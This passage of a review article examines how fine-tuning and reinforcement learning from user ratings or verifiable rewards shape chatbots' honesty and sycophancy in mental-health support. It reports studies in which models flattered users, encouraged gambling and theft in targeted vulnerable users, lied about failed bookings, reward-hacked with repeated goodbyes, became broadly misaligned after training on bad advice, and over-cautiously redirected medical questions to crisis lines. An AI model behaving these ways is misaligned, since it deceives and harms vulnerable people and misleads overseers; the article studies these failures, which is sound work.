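The warm copy did worse than the copy with the original tone in only four of these 12 comparisons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. The MASK results also show that fine-tuning can be unpredictable, since the same data made two models much less honest and the third much more honest.

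But another of their experiments suggests that warmth does some harm. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Copies of the three models trained on uniformly warm responses kept most of their other scores but lost 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK. Other copies learned to vary their tone, for example by being direct about maths, firm about false claims and warm in emotional conversations. Their MASK scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. Warmth therefore seems to have reduced honesty in all three models, although this experiment had no copy with the original tone.

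The study also could not have detected much of an increase in sycophancy from warm training, because the untouched models already chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 94% to 96% of the time on its sycophancy test. Even the Llama copy trained to be firm about false claims chose the matching answer about 90% of the time.

In this study, adding emotion to a question slightly reduced sycophancy, but it also lowered the unmodified Llama model's accuracy on a test of medical reasoning from 43% to 29%. The model was sometimes too cautious, directing users to crisis support instead of answering their medical question.

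The two studies can both be right about the models they tested. In small models, any further training may do so much damage that it hides the effect of tone, while the cold copies of larger models show that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy. To settle this, researchers would need to train warm, cold and original-tone copies of a large model on the same conversations, then ask them open questions with and without a false belief. There is good evidence that warmth training can reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

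### An early comparison of specialised models

Training on mental health or medical text does not guarantee better judgement about either. In *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare*, Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan (2024) showed five models conversations in which a user had symptoms of psychosis or mania and Llama-2 70B had given an unsafe or borderline reply. They asked each model whether the user was in an emergency and whether the reply was safe.

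| Model | Recognised the emergency | Called the reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 10% |
| Llama-2 13B | 96% | 45% |
| Llama-2 70B | 65% | 18% |
| MentaLLaMA 7B, fine-tuned for mental health | 57% | 57% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned for medicine | 51% | 12% |

The two fine-tuned models recognised fewer emergencies than any of the ordinary ones. But every user in the test was in an emergency, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Llama-2 7B may have been answering yes regardless of the case, since it also approved 90% of the bad replies. MentaLLaMA was the best at spotting bad replies. PMC-LLaMA gave no clear answer about the emergency in 17% of cases, and these counted as failures, so its low score partly reflects trouble following instructions.

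Grabb and colleagues did not train these models or compare them with copies trained on other text, so the cause of the lower scores is unknown. The 100 answers from each model came from only 10 or 20 conversations (the paper describes the sampling in two ways). All five models are now old. The study is still a useful warning against treating a label such as "fine-tuned for mental health" as evidence of safety.

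### When bad advice spreads

Warmth training changed something the researchers had told GPT-4o to leave alone. Training on harmful examples can have much broader effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure computer code and then, when asked unrelated questions, expressed a willingness to kill people and goals like taking over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

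Fine-tuning on bad health advice can have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers produced more misalignment than fine-tuning on the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

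Later studies measure how far the behaviour spreads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time to questions outside its training subject. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its share of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. Questions about safety and harm usually produced the most bad answers, but questions about everyday relationships also produced some, and someone seeking emotional support might well ask either kind.

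Fine-tuning on false but harmless answers can make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on such answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model had rated the answers as false beforehand, the more misaligned it became. With maths, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% to more than 60% as the training answers became more wrong. After training, the model gave the wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probabilities to the true ones. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

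These models learned from large sets of wrong answers, whereas a company's counselling examples would more likely contain a few mistakes among many good responses. The experiments don't show how many mistakes it takes to make a model misaligned, but they give a company reason to test a fine-tuned model on subjects outside its training data as well as on counselling. Stopping training early may also help, because the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned their intended task before they became misaligned.

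### From small open models to commercial ones

Researchers often run these experiments on small open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This lets them choose every training example and setting, and repeat the training cheaply. Ibrahim and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which did not let them set the learning rate directly.

Tests on small models can misjudge how harmful fine-tuning would be in a large commercial model. Small models seem to lose general ability more easily, as Llama 8B did, which could exaggerate the harm. They could also understate it, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models became more misaligned, although the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. The OLMo result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can become badly misaligned too, so the training data probably matters as well as size.

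More fundamentally, a fine-tuned model may not have a stable trait at all. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that fine-tuned model organisms often contradicted themselves, while leading commercial models rarely did. If a model organism endorses a user's delusion in one run and rejects it in the next, a remedy that works on it might only make a damaged model more consistent, and might do nothing for a commercial model that endorses the delusion every time.

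Commercial chatbots also go through several more stages of training, which could correct the effects of warmth or add to them. For example, training on user approval could make a model agreeable even if the company never wrote an agreeable example. Ibrahim and colleagues used ordinary conversations, so a companion app trained on intimate ones might be less accurate than their warm models. The researchers expect many developers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs. The experiments resemble the training of those products fairly closely, but outsiders can't confirm whether training for warmth, a possible cause of errors in ChatGPT or Claude, actually causes them.

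The companies could check it themselves by saving a copy of a model after each stage of training and running the same tests on each copy.

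## Reinforcement learning from user approval

User ratings are a poor measure of whether a reply was good for the person who rated it. They are still a tempting reward for reinforcement learning because they cost nothing and come from the people the product is meant to please.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication and has never felt better. The chatbot congratulates him, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. Three weeks later he is in hospital with mania, but his rating still counts in the reply's favour. He might have given a thumbs-down to a reply urging him to ring his psychiatrist.

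The user rated the reply within seconds, so the rating recorded how the reply felt. It also favoured validation, as ratings did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It did not reflect the later hospital stay, because people seldom return to an old chat to change a rating.

Ratings from real users fit this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. The researchers used Claude models to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

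Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also received higher ratings than average. Those in which users had acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values received much lower ratings, often because the users regretted what they had done. A thumbs-down can therefore reflect harm that a user has noticed, but someone who has come to believe a delusion hasn't noticed any. The researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

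### The therapy-talk experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on such ratings can do. It uses several kinds of simulated conversation, including "therapy-talk", in which a user tells a chatbot about a temptation, such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and the chatbot replies once.

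Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 opening messages for these users. Each came with a profile listing the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another copy of the same model supplied the users' feedback. Training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a new batch of users.
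2. The feedback model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 would make 7.2.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations become positive examples, standing in for a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth become negative ones. The rest play no part in training.
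4. Training makes replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

For the last step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users rarely compare two replies to the same message.

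At first, every user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The chatbot initially gave sound advice, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged people to give in to their temptations. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and describes the theft as borrowing.

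Nobody had written a reply like that for the chatbot to copy. Its replies varied at random, the slightly more encouraging ones scored higher, and each round of training started where the last had ended. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In another setting, where users couldn't see that a booking had failed, the Llama chatbot learned to tell them it had succeeded.

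### Targeting 2% of users

Many people who tell a therapist about their gambling want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. One group, the gameable users, had profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users still rewarded encouragement. The other group had profiles that described independent people, and these users rewarded sound advice.

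Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others appropriately. The researchers also created two users who differed only in their character traits, and the same model encouraged harmful behaviour in one and gave the other sound advice.

To see why, consider a simplified incentive in which each user gives a reward of 1 for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind.

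| What the chatbot does | Reward from the 98% | Reward from the 2% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

If 98% of users approve of a chatbot's sound advice, the chatbot can raise its average approval only by winning over the other 2%. Training pushes it to do this even if nobody at the company wants it to.

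The chatbot can raise its score by targeting gameable users even if it identifies them imperfectly. For example, if 200 of 10,000 users are gameable, and a trait appears in 90% of them and 1% of the others, then 180 gameable users and 98 others have the trait. Encouraging everyone with the trait gains 180 points and loses 98, a net gain of 82, although about a third of the people encouraged wanted sound advice. If the trait appeared in 5% of the others, encouragement would gain 180 points and lose 490, so the chatbot would score higher by giving everyone sound advice.

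The chatbot can also learn to target users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only sign that a user was gameable was a liking for red, while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible.

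### What averages and standard tests miss

In the simplified example, targeting raises average satisfaction from 98% to 100%, which would appear as an improvement on a company's dashboard. Overall, 2% of replies would be harmful, but the rate would be 0% for most users and 100% for the gameable ones. Someone who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful replies. To find the problem, the company would have to compare groups of users, and it might not know which groups to compare.

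Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and one toxic language test on their trained models. The sycophancy tests used quiz questions for which the user suggested an answer, and requests for feedback on work the user claimed to like or have written. In the toxicity test, the model finished sentences. Training often left these scores unchanged, even when every user in training was gameable. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

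None of these tests involves a gullible person asking whether to start drinking again, so a model could pass them and still encourage such a person to drink. The harmful behavior did carry over to some of the other simulated settings. For instance, a model trained to give advice on risky decisions also lied about bookings.

Another language model could easily spot the harmful therapy-talk replies by reading the conversations. But outside researchers seldom have access to conversations like those a company used to train its model.

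### Safety data and judge models

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing existing safety datasets into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful therapy-talk replies, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The safety examples probably contained few cues that marked a user as gameable, so the model could learn to behave well in general and still make an exception for those users.

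Filtering with a judge model worked somewhat better. GPT-4o mini removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data, even if users had rated them highly. In training on AI feedback, by contrast, the judge's scores are themselves the reward. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

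In therapy-talk, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge often failed to detect this, even though its input showed the failed booking and its instructions were to check for deception.

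Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either. When the researchers had a trained therapy-talk model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. It is unclear whether the written reasoning reflected how the model arrived at its replies.

### Limits of the simulation

The researchers instructed the feedback model, when playing a gameable user, to like harmful encouragement from the chatbot. The experiment shows how such feedback can affect training but doesn't measure how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to have this effect. That minority could also have disproportionate influence if its members rate more often. If 2% of users were gameable and each left five times as many ratings as other users, they would supply about 9% of the ratings.

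The therapy dialogues lasted a single turn, so a user never came back to say they had lost their home because of the gambling. A real user who came back might give a thumbs-down. Exploratory experiments used conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the models became no more harmful than with one or two turns.

A real chatbot would also rarely see "gullible" written in a user's profile, so it would have to infer this from messages or stored memories. In follow-up experiments without profiles, the chatbot could sometimes do so. When gameable and other users began with identical messages, it had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others. But half the users in these follow-ups were gameable. As the example of the 10,000 users suggests, when gameable users are rare, the chatbot needs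 a much more reliable clue for targeting them to increase its total reward.

The harm ratings could also exaggerate the targeting for milder problems, because GPT-4o mini, which judged the replies, counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it saw that the user was gullible. This can't explain why the chatbot encouraged theft. None of these limits changes the main finding, that a simple training method can produce targeted harm without anyone intending it.

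### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

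OpenAI trains its models with several weighted rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change of weights can be enough to reverse which reply wins. In this invented example, the main reward prefers a candid reply and users prefer a flattering one:

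| | Main reward | User approval | Total at weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The two rewards' scores for each reply stay the same, but the flattering reply gets the higher total reward once user approval makes up more than a third of the weighting.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users gave positive results. Such trials use thumbs ratings among other measures, so, like the new reward, they count flattery as a success if users approve of it.

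This resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues but doesn't replicate it. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward, which could show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. It also did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but a change affecting only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

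In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could penalise advice that users come to regret, but it would do less to protect users who are happily dependent on the chatbot or who still believe what it told them.

### Training on "Love" reactions

A live experiment at Meta measured the effect of user approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a reply from Meta's chatbot with a heart (the "Love" reaction). They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

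The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to one of the three and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
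| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so a 28% increase raises the rate to roughly 1.3 per 1,000. Because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, the model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes several times in a row. This is reward hacking, since saying goodbye gets hearts without helping anyone.

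Other changes matter more for someone in distress. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward. Scholich and colleagues found that therapists already thought chatbots asked too few. Safety scores also fell, and the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence is a particular concern. The study did not measure users' well-being or look for targeting of vulnerable people.

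Users can also exploit this kind of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback can make a model spread false information to all its users.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Companies also train models on preferences from paid annotators, who are usually not asking for help themselves. An earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). More recent research suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this implies and often justified.

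*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The Meta team had a language model grade pairs of replies from three public datasets of human preferences, then checked whether the reply people preferred was more or less agreeable than the other. Ties were the most common result. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

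Agreement was often appropriate, such as when the user stated a fact correctly. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena is the most like a thumbs-up button of the three datasets, because real users choose the reply they personally like.

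Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y, π(y) is its probability after training, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose flattery over candour 55% of the time. By the formula for reward models given earlier, the reward for flattery is then about 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4. A model that originally flattered 10% of the time would then flatter about 45% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two caused an increase in sycophancy.

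A reward model can also be less biased than users' ratings. *Who's in Charge?* used 360 prompts written to draw out replies that could distort a user's judgement, and sampled 32 replies to each. Selecting among these replies with a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, didn't change the rate of distorting replies much. Selecting by raw thumbs ratings might have raised it.

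### Clinically unreliable preferences

Even an accurate record of what people prefer may be a poor guide to what is good for them, particularly when they are ill. Tahseen (2026) argues this in *When AI Colludes*, using the psychiatric term "collusion". Collusion is a clinician's error of accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it, whether or not the patient is being dishonest. For example, a patient who wants to avoid being detained in hospital may play down symptoms, so a psychiatrist compares what the patient says with their behaviour, their history and relatives' reports.

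Tahseen, who works in the British National Health Service, argues that something similar can happen in AI training under three conditions: nobody has assessed how reliable the person's input is, training rewards agreement with it, and nothing checks it against other evidence. Training on a thumbs-up from someone in a manic episode would meet all three. The comparison fits pre-training less well, because its data includes textbooks and research that can correct a mistaken account.

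Tahseen proposes that clinicians help write rules for when annotators should prefer a reply that challenges the user. Developers would publish how well annotators agreed under these rules, and compare the model's behaviour before and after training on the new preferences. The article is a conceptual argument, and Tahseen acknowledges that nobody has shown that involving clinicians this way would make models safer. Tahseen also claims that OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update documents sycophancy that was absent from the pre-trained model, but OpenAI's posts do not compare the updated model with the pre-trained one.

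Clinicians may not agree on which replies to prefer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

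This measure can be low just because the replies are all about equally good. But the psychiatrists' scores also differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they attributed this to different priorities. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Training a model on their average scores could teach it a compromise that none of them would use with a patient.

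Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree with one another. They also rated the general quality of isolated replies, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Tahseen's rules would cover narrower questions, such as whether a reply accepted an apparent delusion as fact, which psychiatrists might agree on more easily.

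## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

User ratings and psychiatrists' scores both vary with the person giving them. A verifiable reward avoids this because a program assigns it using a fixed check, such as comparing the model's answer with a known correct one. In mathematics and coding, the check can be exact. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with the recent progress of models that reason step by step.

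A program can check only a few things in a supportive conversation, such as one with the user described earlier, who hasn't slept properly in weeks and can't see the point of anything.

| What the program checks | How it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Compares the model's "low" or "high" with a label already attached to the message | The model answers "high" and then says nothing useful to the user |
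| Exam answer | Compares the chosen options with an answer key | The model knows the symptoms of depression but doesn't ask about suicide |
| Format | Looks for required tags or fields | The model puts a cold or dangerous reply in the right format |

Good care as a whole can't be graded against a set of correct answers. Two good therapists might reply differently to the same user, and whether either reply helped depends partly on what the user does over the following weeks.

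### Checking a risk label

Of the three checks, the risk label is the most closely tied to safety, but someone has to supply it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 people about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. The researchers turned the answers into short case descriptions and compared GPT-4's and Claude 3 Sonnet's assessments with each person's own rating of the danger. The models identified the type of risk well and agreed substantially with people about its severity, but they did worse on suicidality than on partner violence or substance misuse.

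The researchers chose self-ratings partly because even structured clinical assessments predict suicide only modestly well. They were testing models rather than training them, but a developer who used such labels as a reward would face the same choice between self-ratings and clinicians' labels. The program can verify only that the model's answer matches the label, so a model trained on self-ratings would learn to match how people remember their own danger, and one trained on clinicians' labels would learn the clinicians' mistakes too.

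Rare risks cause another problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages (5%) are high risk. The table compares a model that always answers "low" with a hypothetical model that tries to detect the high-risk messages.

| Model | High-risk messages found | Low-risk messages labelled correctly | Accuracy | Score if each high-risk message counts 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "low" | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 950 |
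| Looks for danger | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90% | 1,710 |

Because low-risk messages are 19 times as common as high-risk ones, a reward of 1 for each correct label would favour a model that labels every message low-risk. Giving high-risk messages 19 times the weight would instead favour a model that detects them. Choosing the weight, like setting a crisis detector's threshold, involves a trade-off between missed crises and false alarms.

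A model's reward can rise without the model improving. In simulations described in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker accepted more and more responses, but the share that were correct eventually fell. Training rewarded the errors that the checker let through just as it rewarded correct responses. Auditing more of those errors made them less common.

### How GRPO works

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train a model on such rewards. A "policy" in reinforcement learning is the model's way of choosing what to do. For each message, the model produces a group of responses, and the program gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

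A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r_i is the reward for response i. If four responses get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224.

| Response | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Training makes the tokens in responses 3 and 4 more probable and those in responses 1 and 2 less probable. To keep any single update small, GRPO maximises this quantity for each token:

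min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the response. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in response 4 no longer increases the training objective once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before. Developers usually also add the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

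An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits its updates in the same way but trains a second model to predict the reward. It then compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

Because advantages are relative, GRPO can push a model towards the best of several bad responses. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 produce the same four advantages as those in the table. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that message. This matters for rare risks because a model that answers "low" all four times to a high-risk message gets four identical rewards, so GRPO cannot correct the mistake. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports a related problem in its experiments, where rewards based only on the outcome levelled off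 within a few steps and left little training signal.

### Psyche-R1 and exam questions

Psyche-R1, a Chinese-language model with 7 billion parameters, learned partly from exam answers. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Psyche-R1*) started with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning to train it on psychology questions with worked reasoning and on support dialogues to which a language model had added expressions of empathy. They then trained it with GRPO on about 27,000 questions, including 19,000 that three other models had all answered wrongly.

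The reward combined a format score and an answer score. A response earned 1.25 for putting its reasoning between the required tags and its answer afterwards, and −1 for any other format. It earned a further 1 for choosing exactly the right options, a fraction for an incomplete answer with no wrong options, and −1 otherwise. If the right options were A, C and D, choosing A and C would earn two-thirds of a point, while choosing A, B and C would lose a point. Once every response in a group has the right format, the 1.25 raises all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the advantages.

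The researchers tested the model on multiple-choice questions from China's national exam for psychological counsellors. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly after different stages of training.

| Training | Case analysis | Professional ethics | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0% | 73.4% | 63.8% |
| GRPO only | 36.7% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.5% | 83.8% | 73.4% |
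| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 67.1% | 86.1% | 79.1% |

Adding GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised the case analysis score by almost 19 points. But the GRPO stage also used new questions, which may account for some of the gain. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on those same questions with supervised fine-tuning.

Psyche-R1 averaged 74.4% on this exam, slightly more than the 73.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times its size. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher when incomplete answers received partial credit, and it also led on a second exam, 78.3% to 74.9%. Training the starting model only on empathetic dialogues lowered its average on the first exam from 57.9% to 51.1%, so learning to sound supportive did not by itself improve its knowledge of psychology.

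A model can pass an exam and still be a poor counsellor. The researchers had GPT-4o judge 200 counselling examples, and Psyche-R1 scored higher than its starting model on all four measures. Among the psychological models tested, it scored best for empathy but not for counselling strategy or attitude. Training on the empathetic dialogues could explain these gains without GRPO, since the researchers compared the training stages only on exam questions. Dai and colleagues say the model should not handle crises.

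### RLVER and the simulated user's mood

In 2025 researchers at Tencent tried to apply verifiable rewards to the conversation itself. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to improve the mood of simulated users. Each user had a personality, a background story and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise or help with self-reflection. A training conversation worked like this:

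1. The simulated user describes a problem.
2. The model replies. Its prompt says that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the relationship closer.
3. DeepSeek-V3, the language model playing the user, analyses whether the reply fits the hidden intention and how the character would feel. It then raises or lowers a mood score by up to 10 points, on a scale from 0 to 100.
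4. The simulated user answers in keeping with the new mood. The conversation ends when the mood reaches the top of the scale, falls too low, or reaches the limit of ten turns. (An appendix gives the number of turns as eight.)

The reward is the final mood score divided by 100:

r = e_T / 100

Here e_T is the mood after the last turn. If a conversation starts at a mood of 50 and four replies change it by +6, −4, +8 and +5, it ends at 65 and the reward is 0.65. The researchers trained some versions with PPO and others with GRPO, which compared groups of four conversations. Final moods of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the four rewards in the GRPO example above.

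Some versions also had to write out their reasoning before each reply, and got a reward of zero if they left out the required tags. The table shows results on the Sentient Benchmark, which scores models by the simulated user's final mood. A failure is a conversation that ends with a mood score below 10. The last column covers everyday chat instead of emotional support.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Failures | Everyday chat |
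|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version of the small model scored 79.2, up from 13.3, which is close to the scores of much larger commercial models. It lost little general ability, as its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its coding score rose slightly.

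However, DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and evaluation. The 100 test scenarios were separate from the 500 used in training, but they covered the same eight hidden intentions. The model could therefore have learned to give responses that score well with DeepSeek-V3 in particular, while GPT-4o and Gemini had not been trained with that simulator. In everyday chat, which was further from the training scenarios, the best version was still about 20 points behind both.

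The researchers also built a stricter simulator that kept its intention hidden and was harder to please. The best version scored 59.6 with it, down from 79.2 with the ordinary one. Some of that drop is to be expected from a harder test. A model trained with the stricter simulator did worse, scoring 44.7 on the harder test and 66.4 on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. They also note that the ordinary simulator could respond well to general encouragement even when a reply missed its goal, which would make it easier to learn from but less demanding as a test of listening.

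As training went on, the models used more praise and more of what the researchers call "deep empathy", while advice remained rare. The researchers interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and sharing personal experiences. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and its agreement may be sycophancy, so the increase in this category doesn't show how much of the change was better listening.

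### Whether the mood score is verifiable

The score is arguably verifiable because people can inspect how it was produced. For every reply, the simulator records how it interpreted the model's meaning, whether this suited the user's intention, and how the character felt. A researcher who knows the intention can look for mood changes that make no sense, such as a user who wants criticism becoming happier after flattery. A reward model that outputs a single number provides no such record. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that the mood score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

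Researchers can inspect the score, but they have no answer key to check it against. The division by 100 is a fixed rule, but the mood changes that lead up to it are a language model's judgements, and another model might give the same reply +2 instead of +7. The written analysis also may not reflect how the simulator arrived at its number. If a verifiable reward has to come from a fixed check, this one is closer to AI feedback. *Echo-N1* (2025), another project to train an empathetic companion, treats the task as non-verifiable and takes its rewards from models that rate empathy and human-like style.

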